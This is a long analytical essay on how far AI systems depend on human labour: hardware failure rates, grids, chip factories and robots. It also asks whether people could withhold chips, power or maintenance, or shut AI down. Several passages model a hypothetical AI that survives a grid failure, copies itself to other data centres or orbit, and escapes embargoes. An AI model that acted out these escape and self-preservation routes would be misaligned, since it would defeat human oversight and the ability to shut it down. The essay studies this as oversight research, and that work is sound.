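Software already does much of the work of keeping the chips busy. On its own clusters, NVIDIA automates the diagnosis of faults and the switch to spare machines, because doing this by hand is impractical at scale. But software can't remove a dead part. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month, often badly enough that the manufacturer had to repair it. If every failure were permanent and nobody repaired anything, half the machines would be gone in about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher one.

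Spare machines would delay the decline. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from an American supercomputer to estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% more machines than they use, to cover those awaiting repair. With no repairs, a 20% margin would last nine months at IBM's lower rate and less than four at the higher. Network equipment fails less often. At the Chinese company Alibaba, only 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, or less than 1% a year, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

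How much work a failure interrupts depends on what the chips are doing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, Datacenter Dynamics reported. Training is fragile because thousands of chips work in step, so one bad chip can stop them all. Meta's training still ran 90% of the time, according to the computing specialist Lockwood. An AI that only had to survive could do without training, and a failed chip would then stop only the copies running on it.

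These rates cover computing equipment but not the building around it. A cooling failure can force a whole hall of servers to shut down within minutes, so an unattended data centre might stop long before its chips wore out. How long it lasted would depend on the pumps and valves, and on whether anyone had designed them to run without a technician.

### A million chips without replacements

In Meta's training run, faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions and faulty memory caused another 72. Together, that is a failure rate of 1.3% for the 16,384 chips over 54 days, or about 9% a year. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites the same annual rate from a report about the run.

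At 9%, the owner of a million chips has to replace about 90,000 every year. If no replacements came, 910,000 would be left after one year, 828,000 after two, and half after a little over seven.

The true rate is probably lower. Meta counted interruptions, and a chip that crashes may work perfectly well after a restart. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page that deserves less weight than Meta's own records, estimates that between 2.5% and 6% of such chips fail permanently each year, with 4% as its central figure. The difference matters a lot over time:

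| Chips failing each year | Replacements needed per million chips | Years until half are gone, with no replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25,000 | 27 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 17 |
| 6% | 60,000 | 11 |
| 9% | 90,000 | 7 |

The table assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. If they wear out after five to seven years, as Heninger says, the losses would start slowly and then come almost all at once. The H100 went on sale only in 2022, so none has been in use for ten years yet.

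Nearly all the work of replacing chips is in making them. At one hour per chip, 50 full-time technicians could install 90,000 replacements a year.

### Why the power would go first

A chip with years of life left stops the moment its electricity does, and electricity needs more constant attention than chips do.

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Automatic controls make the small corrections, but people deal with much of what goes wrong. In August 2003 the alarm software failed in a control room in Ohio, and the operators didn't realise that they were losing power lines. About an hour after the first line touched a tree, a blackout began to spread, and it cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. With better luck and mild weather, an unattended grid might last much longer, but trees would keep growing towards the lines with nobody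 to cut them back.

Power stations would stop at different times. Coal stations often have weeks of fuel on site, though people usually drive the machines that move it. Gas-fired stations rely on pipelines and their compressors. A nuclear reactor can go 18 months or more between refuellings, but its safety systems shut it down when the surrounding grid fails. Dams, wind farms and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, so they would probably be the last to stop, and a data centre connected directly to one of them could keep running after the grid fails.

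No utility will test how long its grid would keep running without staff, so any figure for a whole grid is a guess. The critic of Byrnes's thought experiment guessed two weeks at most. When the grid fails, data centres run on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators, which typically have enough fuel for a day or two. A million chips that could have lasted for years might therefore all be off within a month.

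The chips would not be ruined, though, because a chip hardly wears while it is switched off. If robots restored the power a year later, most of the chips might still work. Some AI would have to keep running in the meantime to direct the robots, perhaps on solar power, as in Byrnes's thought experiment.

Neither Cotra nor Lee had a figure for how many people electricity production needs, and Cotra would like someone to find out how automated it is. Counting everyone in the industry would greatly overstate the number AI needs, since most of them also supply homes and shops. Generating the electricity may take few people. An American nuclear station employs several hundred people and can produce most of the electricity that a million chips use. Many more people maintain the grid and produce the fuel and spare parts, and it is hard to say how many of them AI could do without.

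### Chip factories and the people who repair their machines

TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, has more than 40,000. Neither figure measures how many people AI needs, because both companies also serve phone and car makers, and both rely on thousands of suppliers whose employees aren't included.

In modern chip factories, vehicles on overhead tracks already carry silicon wafers between machines. Lee suspects that chip makers have automated most of the routine work, and that people remain because the machines sometimes break. Even with more robots to carry things, a factory would still need someone who knows each machine to be available, including at night.

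A stopped factory can be hard to restart. Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal production, even though its workforce was intact. Lee imagines a worse case in which everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

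Cotra listed TSMC's level of automation among the things she wanted to know, so the debate produced no estimate of how long such a factory could run by itself. Days seem more likely than months, because chip-making continuously uses up gases and chemicals, and a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment can keep running while ruining every wafer.

### Mines, cables and lorries

Mining is already more automated than many factories. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trains and many driverless trucks, which people supervise from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still repair the vehicles and blast the rock, so the mines would presumably shut down soon if these workers stopped working.

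A mine's closure might not affect the rest of the supply chain for a while. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a leading source of the very pure quartz that chip makers' suppliers need. The mines reopened within weeks, and existing stocks kept chip production going. How long AI could keep running without a particular mine depends mostly on how much of its product is stockpiled, which varies by material.

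Lee thinks people will be hardest to replace in this part of the economy. He mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. Driverless lorries could take over much of the transport, but someone would have to load and unload them. Nobody in the debate has a good figure for how many such people AI relies on. Lee loosely guessed tens of millions for a heavily automated economy, but he allowed for anything from millions to hundreds of millions.

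### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might exist within five. In separate forecasts, Cotra gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

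They disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it, because the human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Collier, their interviewer, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors even to record what a skilled hand feels, which leaves little data to train them on. Other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as lidar partly makes up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

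Lee puts even more weight on durability. A million-dollar prototype that runs for two hours and needs repairs every few days is far less durable than a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He thinks this problem has also held back much simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits are the reasons.

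Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted extrapolating manufacturing costs, which tend to fall predictably as output grows, but thought reliability was harder to forecast. He said Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

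Cotra gave two answers to the problem of unwritten know-how in Lee's story of the vanished chip workers. The first is that companies will have trained AI on what those workers do, since automating it is profitable. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer matters more because it covers jobs that nobody thought worth automating. But trial and error takes time and materials, so it would work much better for an AI with ten years of spare chips than for one whose electricity is about to fail.

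Lee also questioned the profits. Replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would make the factory much faster. If America lacks expertise, a dexterous robot doesn't supply it. He agreed with Cotra that anyone who could build more factories would make a lot of money, but they disagreed about whether robots would make that possible.

Lee also expects companies to leave the last 1% of each job to people because it is cheaper. Suppose AI needs 50 million people today and machines take over 99% of their work. The remaining work would employ 500,000 people full-time if they could always be wherever it was. But if it were spread over a million workplaces that each needed one person on hand around the clock, it would take about four million people. This is why Lee's estimates stay high even when he assumes very capable machines.

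Cotra also suggests that superintelligent AI might not need humanoid robots. It could direct laboratory work that led straight to the microscopic self-copying machines she imagines, without waiting for an automated industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades of research. Much of the gap between their forecasts comes from disagreement about how quickly a very intelligent system could invent new physical technology, and data on the number of robots won't settle it.

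### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even if they weren't very good, would count against his view, because he would take it as a sign that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon.

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. At the start of 2026, Cotra put world production at around 10,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives several counts for the first half of that year. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese total above 40,000 from a second Chinese industry group. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but all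 of them show much faster growth than Cotra's example of doubling every year. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for China's whole year from 28,000 to 50,000.

Suppose the world makes 44,000 in 2026 and production then doubles every year. Production would reach 45 million a year in 2036, for a total of about 90 million by then. That is close to 100 million, the lower end of Lee's estimate of how many it would take to replace people. So Cotra's ten years don't require implausible growth in manufacturing, at least by the standard of the past year.

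They do require robots that last. Making 45 million robots a year would keep fewer than 900,000 working at any time if each was beyond repair after a week, but could eventually keep 225 million working if each lasted five years.

It is also unclear how much useful work the new robots do. Li (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has outpaced proven demand, and that the industry must now show that its robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale. Lee's test was based on the assumption that rising numbers would mean buyers were getting value for their money. Robots bought for research or display would not show that, so the surge should move Lee towards Cotra's view, but by less than the numbers alone would justify.

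In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, most of which an eight-year-old could manage. Within four months, the start-up Physical Intelligence had a robot doing ten of them, including peeling an orange. But according to Lee's own newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), the robot succeeded only 52% of the time and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost every task. If each failure wastes a full attempt, one success takes between 8 and 19 times as long as it would take a person. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, such as making a bed and hammering in a nail, and more than seven months later nobody had announced a solution to any of them.

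Robots' learning has improved faster than their performance. Physical Intelligence used 176 examples to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026 another start-up, Generalist, announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. A third, Skild AI, soon announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. Cotra's forecast relies on this kind of progress. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* likewise attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware.

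Humanoid robots still have hardware problems. Unitree's G1, one of the most common models, overheats. A year or two ago it could carry a light box for about five minutes before it had to cool down for half an hour or more, so it took at least seven robots to keep one working at all times. By July 2026 it could work for 5 to 15 minutes and then needed 10 minutes to cool down, which reduces the number to two or three. Other faults take longer to find. At Agility Robotics, a few robots began to fall over when they crouched, but only after thousands of steps. Engineers eventually traced the problem to a circuit board that flexed until a cable came loose.

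An unattended AI would have to find and fix faults like that one in the same robots it used for repairs. Better AI would help with the diagnosis, but some faults appear only after months of use, however clever the designer is. The evidence on this point still favours Lee, though it doesn't support his figure of fifty years, since a machine can improve a great deal in ten.

### Robots in data centres, and data centres in orbit

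Data centres should be an easy place to start automating maintenance, because they are tidy indoor spaces whose owners understand automation and have plenty of money. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables at its site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. More than a year later, the robots were still slower than human technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Its inventory robots can't tell a red warning light from a green one because their cameras are grey-scale.

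One Meta worker said a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The worker didn't claim this for every job, but if it were true of all 50 staff in a building, ten people would remain, or about two per shift. Researchers elsewhere are getting closer to robots that can do complete repairs. In experiments at Microsoft, one robot arm moved tangled cables aside while a second plugged a network component into the port behind them.

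These machines are mostly arms built for particular jobs, with people nearby to do the rest, as Lee predicted. They don't count strongly against Cotra, who also expects specialised machines to take over many tasks before general-purpose robots finish the job. The total number of workers can rise even if the number per chip falls. Meta is building so many data centres that it wants more skilled workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

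A data centre in orbit has no technicians. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip. Sunlight powers such a satellite, so it would keep running if every grid on Earth failed. Nobody can replace chips that break, but enough might survive to keep an orbital data centre running for five years. At a failure rate of 4% a year, 82% of the chips would still work by then, and at 9%, 62% would. Radiation could make more of them fail.

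Putting a data centre in orbit therefore removes the two most urgent needs for people, electricity and on-site repairs, for a few years at a time. It increases other needs, because every replacement requires a rocket as well as a chip factory. For an AI trying to become self-sufficient, a large data centre in orbit would mainly give it more time, which would help only if it could direct capable robots on the ground.

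### A count that both would accept

Cotra wants a detailed, regularly updated map of everything that goes into AI production. It would show what people do and what machines do, and estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Lee didn't object and would watch many of the same things, but he cares most about the cost and repairability of humanoid robots.

Globaia has published part of such a map, an atlas of AI's physical supply chain with 109 stages, from raw materials to AI services, and 394 sites. Researchers could estimate how many people it would take to keep each stage going for a week, a year and ten years. The three numbers would be very different, because AI needs grid operators but hardly any miners to run for a week, and it needs both to run for ten years.

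A count of the people AI's infrastructure needs would have to leave out employees it could run without, and these are difficult to identify without a test. A company could lock the technicians out of one data hall for a month, with a spare hall ready to take over, and record what broke and whether the robots fixed it. The count should include the people who repair the robots. It should also be a total rather than a number per chip, because growth in the industry would otherwise make AI look more independent than it was.

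If the total started at 30 million people, it would have to halve about 15 times to fall to a thousand. It would need to halve every eight months to get there in ten years, or every three years and four months to get there in fifty. A rapid early fall would not settle the disagreement between Lee and Cotra, because Lee also expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, so a drop from 30 million to 300,000 would fit both views. Better evidence for Cotra would be a single facility, such as a chip factory or a power station, that ran for a year with no people, even through unplanned breakdowns.

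## Whether people could withhold what AI needs

Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to make it worse off. AI's dependence on people gives leverage to particular people only if they are hard to replace or can refuse together. Even if AI can't run without tens of millions of people, a technician who refuses to repair a data centre may lose the job to someone else.

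### Three people competing for two partners

In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi reported an experiment in which five people bargained for profit. The five in effect formed a line, where each could deal only with immediate neighbours and complete only one deal per round.

Power-dependence theory predicts that the person in the middle does not have the best position, despite being closest on average to everyone else. Every possible deal involves the second or the fourth person, so at most two deals can happen in a round. The first, third and fifth people all need one of those two as a partner, and one of the three always ends the round with nothing.

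Suppose each deal is worth 24 points and everyone splits it equally. The second and fourth people earn 12 every round, while the other three average 8. Anyone left without a deal can do better by offering a neighbour 13 and keeping 11. Someone else is then left without a partner and has a reason to offer 14.

As the theory predicted, the second and fourth people came to earn the most, and the person in the middle did no better than those at the ends. Computer simulations of larger networks also supported the theory.

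People in this experiment agreed on terms before they traded. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares such trades with favours given in the hope of a return, and predicts that people with better alternatives will exploit that advantage less when they exchange favours. A laboratory experiment in the same article partly supported this prediction. Chip orders and repair contracts are negotiated, so the harsher result, from negotiated trade, probably applies better to them.

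The weaker people can stop the bidding by forming a coalition, one of Emerson's four balancing operations. Cook and Gillmore found in 1984 that a coalition balanced power if it included everyone at a disadvantage. Otherwise, the stronger person could still turn to someone outside it.

### When AI can go to another supplier

Mohseni proves a similar result for AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group ends up at its disagreement point, however badly AI needs the input.

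For example, suppose three firms could each maintain all of an AI's data centres, and each could earn 20 a year doing other work. If one asks for 60, another can ask for 50 and still earn more than it would elsewhere, and the firms will keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 20. The AI pays 20 whether the maintenance is worth 100 or 1,000 to it. If the three firms bargained together and refused to work separately, they could seek a share of what the maintenance is worth to the AI.

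Maintenance would then be a chokepoint, an input that AI needs and can get from only one supplier, or from several acting together. The suppliers' other options matter too. If AI had already taken over the other work they could have done, 20 could fall to 5, and they would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

The result assumes that the remaining suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose an AI needs 100 megawatts and each of three power companies can supply 40. If one refuses, the other two can provide only 80, so each company has some leverage without forming a coalition. Supply this tight is common while the industry is growing quickly, but it gives everyone a reason to build more capacity, and the leverage disappears when the new capacity is finished.

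### The inputs with few suppliers take years to run out

AI chips have several chokepoints. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's designs making up much of the rest. A customer in a dispute with Nvidia therefore has alternatives. But TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs, including those of all three companies. According to TrendForce, it earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. TSMC relies on ASML, the only company that sells the machines for printing the most advanced circuits.

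Computing capacity is also concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China had 15%. Companies owned 80% of that computing power, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total.

Refusing to supply an AI hurts it only from when its stocks run out until it finds a substitute. If an AI has six months of spare parts and needs two years to find another source, a refusal can hurt it for 18 months. The suppliers must also be able to survive the first six months without sales, before the AI runs short.

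| Input | Who could refuse it | When AI would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Many companies, but usually one grid for each data centre | Within days, once the generators ran out of fuel |
| Repairs | Many technicians and contractors | Within days or months, depending on the fault |
| New chips | TSMC, for nearly all leading designs | At once for growth, over years for running AI |
| Machines for printing the most advanced circuits | ASML alone | Years later |

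The inputs that people could cut off quickly tend to have many suppliers. A grid company could cut power to a data centre within hours, but an AI with copies on twenty other grids would lose only a small part of its capacity. Inputs with a single supplier take a long time to run out. If ASML stopped selling its chipmaking machines, existing chips would keep working.

ASML's refusal would still be a serious threat to an AI trying to grow, but a weak one to an AI trying only to survive until it learned to make its own chips, especially if it could make them with older methods, as Byrnes expects.

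Owners have the most direct control because they can switch off their own machines, but they would also lose the most money by doing so. Governments can order owners to stop, and they can refuse export licences. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the American government also has influence over these sales because the machines contain American parts. Owners and governments can use a chokepoint more easily than workers can, because they don't need to persuade thousands of employees to act together.

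### What the chip controls achieved

The United States has used its position in the chip industry against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The restrictions targeted a country and its companies, not an AI, but they show what can happen when someone withholds chips from a capable and determined customer.

The controls hurt DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. Its engineers responded by getting more out of the chips they had. They trained the model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had made slightly weaker to comply with the first version of the rules.

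Chinese buyers also found ways around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Another customer ordered a very large number of chip parts from TSMC, and they ended up with Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Like the power station staff in Karnofsky's story, TSMC's workers could not withhold their help because they didn't know whom they were supplying.

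Substitutes have come more slowly. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Replacing ASML is harder. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of circuit-printing machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones.

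So three years of export controls led China to develop a usable substitute for the chips but not for the machines that make the best ones. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang wanted the controls relaxed, so he had an interest in stressing the harm they did, and China's government was by then discouraging purchases from Nvidia. Even so, when a customer learns to manage without a supplier, the supplier loses leverage that it may not regain.

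An AI trying to escape a chip embargo might be better or worse placed than China. It could put millions of copies of itself to work on the problem, but China has mines, factories, an army and over a billion people. An AI without robots would have to rely on people still willing to help it for all its physical work.

### What the rare-earth controls achieved

China also controls a chokepoint, the supply of rare-earth magnets. In 2024 it refined about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made about 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. Electric motors, including those in humanoid robots, need these magnets.

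In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. These controls had an effect much faster than the chip controls did. In May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Elon Musk said the controls were also affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

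The United States made concessions within months. In early July it lifted restrictions it had imposed in May on sales of chip-design software to China. Later that month it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened AI chip there, a decision that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked to the agreement on magnets. By August, China's magnet exports were again above the previous year's level.

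In October, China announced much wider controls, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. The April licensing rules stayed in force.

Magnets gave China so much leverage because its customers had small stocks and no quick substitute. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company's large new magnet factory was due to start up in 2028. In February 2026 the American government announced a $12 billion programme to stockpile critical minerals, which would help manufacturers hold out longer if China again refused to supply them.

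Japan's experience suggests that full independence takes much longer. In 2010, when Japan got about 90% of its rare earths from China, China held back shipments during a dispute over islands. More than a decade of investment reduced China's share of Japan's supply to about 60%.

The United States and its allies can restrict advanced chips, and China can restrict the magnets that robots need. Together they could slow down any AI trying to build its own infrastructure. But each side has used these restrictions against the other, and each fears falling behind in AI. If one government refuses an AI company, the other may welcome it, much as the second person in Cook and colleagues' line can always turn to a different neighbour.

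### When a few people hold the leverage

Mohseni works through an example in which a chokepoint does hold and a small group controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The group stays above its no-interaction baseline until AI is almost independent, even if AI cares about nobody. Everyone else needs AI to be highly aligned much earlier to stay above theirs. The example assumes that the rest of the population also bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more if the relationship broke down.

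The rest can then be safe only if the few use their leverage on everyone's behalf. They could demand that AI leave farmland alone or pay for public services. But they could also take a payment for themselves, which would cost AI far less. Paying 10,000 people $1 million each per year would cost $10 billion, while paying eight billion people $1,000 each would cost $8 trillion, or 800 times as much. If the smaller payment were enough to satisfy the people who control a chokepoint, AI would have no reason to offer the larger one.

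This problem can arise without any AI bargaining. In August 2025 the American government agreed to license Nvidia's weakened chip for China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would allow a much more powerful chip for 25%. The government had justified its export controls on national security grounds, so it was trading some of this protection for money. It may have had other good reasons, including keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the people the controls were meant to protect had no direct say in the exchange.

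Mohseni therefore recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety. One way to make the few act for the rest is to give the leverage to a government that voters can remove. But Kulveit and colleagues' concern applies here too, since a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour has less reason to use its leverage for them.

### Sharp's theory of refusal

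Workers could in principle create a chokepoint without owning anything. The political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers get all their power from the people they rule, and lose it if enough of those people stop cooperating.

Sharp named six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. When people refuse to obey, a ruler can fall back on punishment, but police officers and soldiers have to carry it out, and they can refuse too. Punishment also works only if people fear it enough to start obeying again.

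Individual refusals achieve little, so people with no organisation of their own usually can't resist a ruler. Sharp wrote that they "can be dealt with one by one." He therefore stressed the importance of unions, churches, local governments and other bodies that can act independently of the ruler. A society with many such bodies can resist even if it has never planned to.

Under this theory, people currently have more power over AI than their lack of ownership suggests. A thousand technicians could withhold maintenance that AI depends on, which no customer could do. But AI could provide some of Sharp's six sources of power for itself. It already has much of the knowledge and many of the skills. It can watch people without hiring informers, and with enough robots it could punish them without police. Sharp thought that the more closely rulers control people's lives, the more help they need.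 That would no longer be true if the same AI system both ruled people and watched them.

Brian Martin and Wendy Varney, who study nonviolent action, consider the theory's focus on individual choice both its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. As they explain in *Nonviolence theory* (2003), its message is that anyone can begin to resist at any time. But a technician with a mortgage and no union may know that refusal would succeed if everyone joined in and still have good reason to go to work.

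Two episodes in American aviation show how much the effect of withholding labour depends on whether employers can find replacements. In August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The government had prepared for the strike. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff kept most flights going, and the strikers lost. In January 2019, during a long government shutdown in which controllers went unpaid, about ten of them failed to come to work at two centres on the east coast that had no spare staff that day. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and the shutdown ended later that day. The president was already under heavy pressure to end it, and the controllers' union denied organising anything, but the ten absences still seem to have mattered more than the 1981 strike.

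Chip workers have less experience of striking. Samsung's largest union began an indefinite strike in July 2024. About 6,500 people joined at first, but the company said production continued without disruption. The strikers returned to work within weeks without an agreement. Automated factories can run for a while with fewer staff, so to stop production, a strike would have to include the people who repair the machines and last until enough machines had broken down.

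### Galtung's objection

Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, raised a problem for theories like Sharp's in 1989 when writing about Israel and the Palestinians. Refusing to work or pay taxes puts pressure on a ruler who wants people's labour or money, but little on one who wants their land and would be glad to see them leave.

The Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987 relied heavily on strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate. Palestinians had some leverage because Israel used them as workers and as customers for its goods. Over the next few years, immigrants from the Soviet Union reduced Israel's need for Palestinian workers, while Palestinians came to depend more on Israel for jobs. The refusal hurt Israel but hurt the Palestinians more, and after nearly four years the occupation continued. Other causes, including the conflict's violence and the choices of foreign governments,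 also affected the outcome, so it is an imperfect test of the theory.

Sharp partly allowed for the problem by listing the ruler's need for what people supply among the factors that determine whether refusal works. Galtung argued that this need can be close to zero. People whose work AI has replaced are in this position, and an AI or a government could let them strike for years because nobody would want the work they were withholding.

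Galtung's answer was what he called the great chain of nonviolence. People who can't influence a ruler directly may be able to do so through a series of intermediaries. Martin and Varney's *Nonviolence and Communication* (2003) describes how this worked in India in 1930, when followers of Gandhi protested against the British salt tax. The police who beat the protesters became, if anything, more ferocious. The campaign had its greatest effect abroad, after an American journalist's reports of the beatings caused outrage in Britain and the United States.

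Galtung saw the chain as a way to overcome psychological distance, since rulers may ignore people they regard as inferior but listen to people more like themselves. It can also help people whom rulers don't depend on. In the American civil rights movement, Black southerners had little leverage over the white politicians who ran their states, but they won support from northern voters. The national government depended on those voters, and it then put pressure on the South.

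For AI, such a chain might run from unemployed office workers to neighbours and relatives who are electricians, and from them to a data centre. It works only if someone at the end of the chain still supplies something AI needs and is willing to take a risk for others. The law may also be an obstacle, because Britain and the United States both restrict strikes in support of workers at another company, and competition law generally forbids suppliers from agreeing with each other not to sell. A coalition to withhold labour or chips from a dangerous AI might therefore need an exemption, which would be far easier to arrange before an emergency than during one.

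### The cost of an emergency shutdown

The fastest way to withhold what AI needs is to switch off the data centres. The threat gives people leverage only if they would be willing to carry it out, and that depends largely on how much they would lose by doing so.

Nobody has shut down AI on a large scale, but accidental computer outages give some idea of the damage that would do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to recover, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

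Much of the damage from shutting down AI could likewise come after the power returned. Many data centres also run payments, email and hospital records, so cutting power to a whole building would do more harm than turning off only its AI chips. A sudden shutdown could also disturb the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same moment after a fault on a power line. Demand dropped by 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. Shutting down in planned stages would be safer, but it would give an AI more time to respond.

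Whoever orders a shutdown would probably be unsure that the danger was real. Suppose a shutdown would do 30 units of harm and a dangerous AI left running would do 1,000. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 3%. If people's reliance on AI raised the harm from a shutdown to 300, the chance would have to be above 30%. By the time the evidence was that strong, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

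The person deciding might also face personal risks that this calculation leaves out. A company director who shut down a harmless AI could be dismissed and sued, while stopping a dangerous one would mostly benefit strangers. Legal protection for good-faith decisions and a public fund to compensate customers would help.

A shutdown by one company or country might achieve little if copies of the AI were running elsewhere. If an AI can move between data centres, any one owner is as easy to replace as the firms that undercut one another in Mohseni's result. Owners would have real leverage only if they agreed to act together and governments could find data centres outside the agreement.

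### What would settle the question

Researchers could estimate three periods for every input on a map like Globaia's: how long stocks would last, how long AI or its owners would need to find a substitute, and how long suppliers could keep refusing to provide it. People have leverage over an input only if stocks would run out before a substitute is found and suppliers could keep refusing beyond that point. In 2025, magnet stocks lasted weeks or months, substitutes were years away, and China could keep withholding supplies. Chips already in use last so long that withholding new ones mainly limits AI's growth.

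The estimates should treat suppliers as one party only if there is evidence that they would act together, such as a signed agreement or a joint exercise. A shutdown exercise involving several owners would show how quickly they could act, what it would cost, and whether any AI systems kept running elsewhere. Governments could begin by shutting down a few sites for an hour. If costs rose from one exercise to the next, people would be losing this leverage even if they could still shut the sites down.

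It is harder to find out whether the few would use their leverage to benefit everyone else, because an exercise can't offer them a real bribe. Past conduct is some guide, and it would be good evidence if a government or company had accepted a loss to enforce a safety rule that mainly protected other people, and had kept enforcing it after a rival offered to supply the same customer. The American sales of chip licences are weak evidence that the few would not, because the government traded away a lead over a rival country, not control over a dangerous AI.
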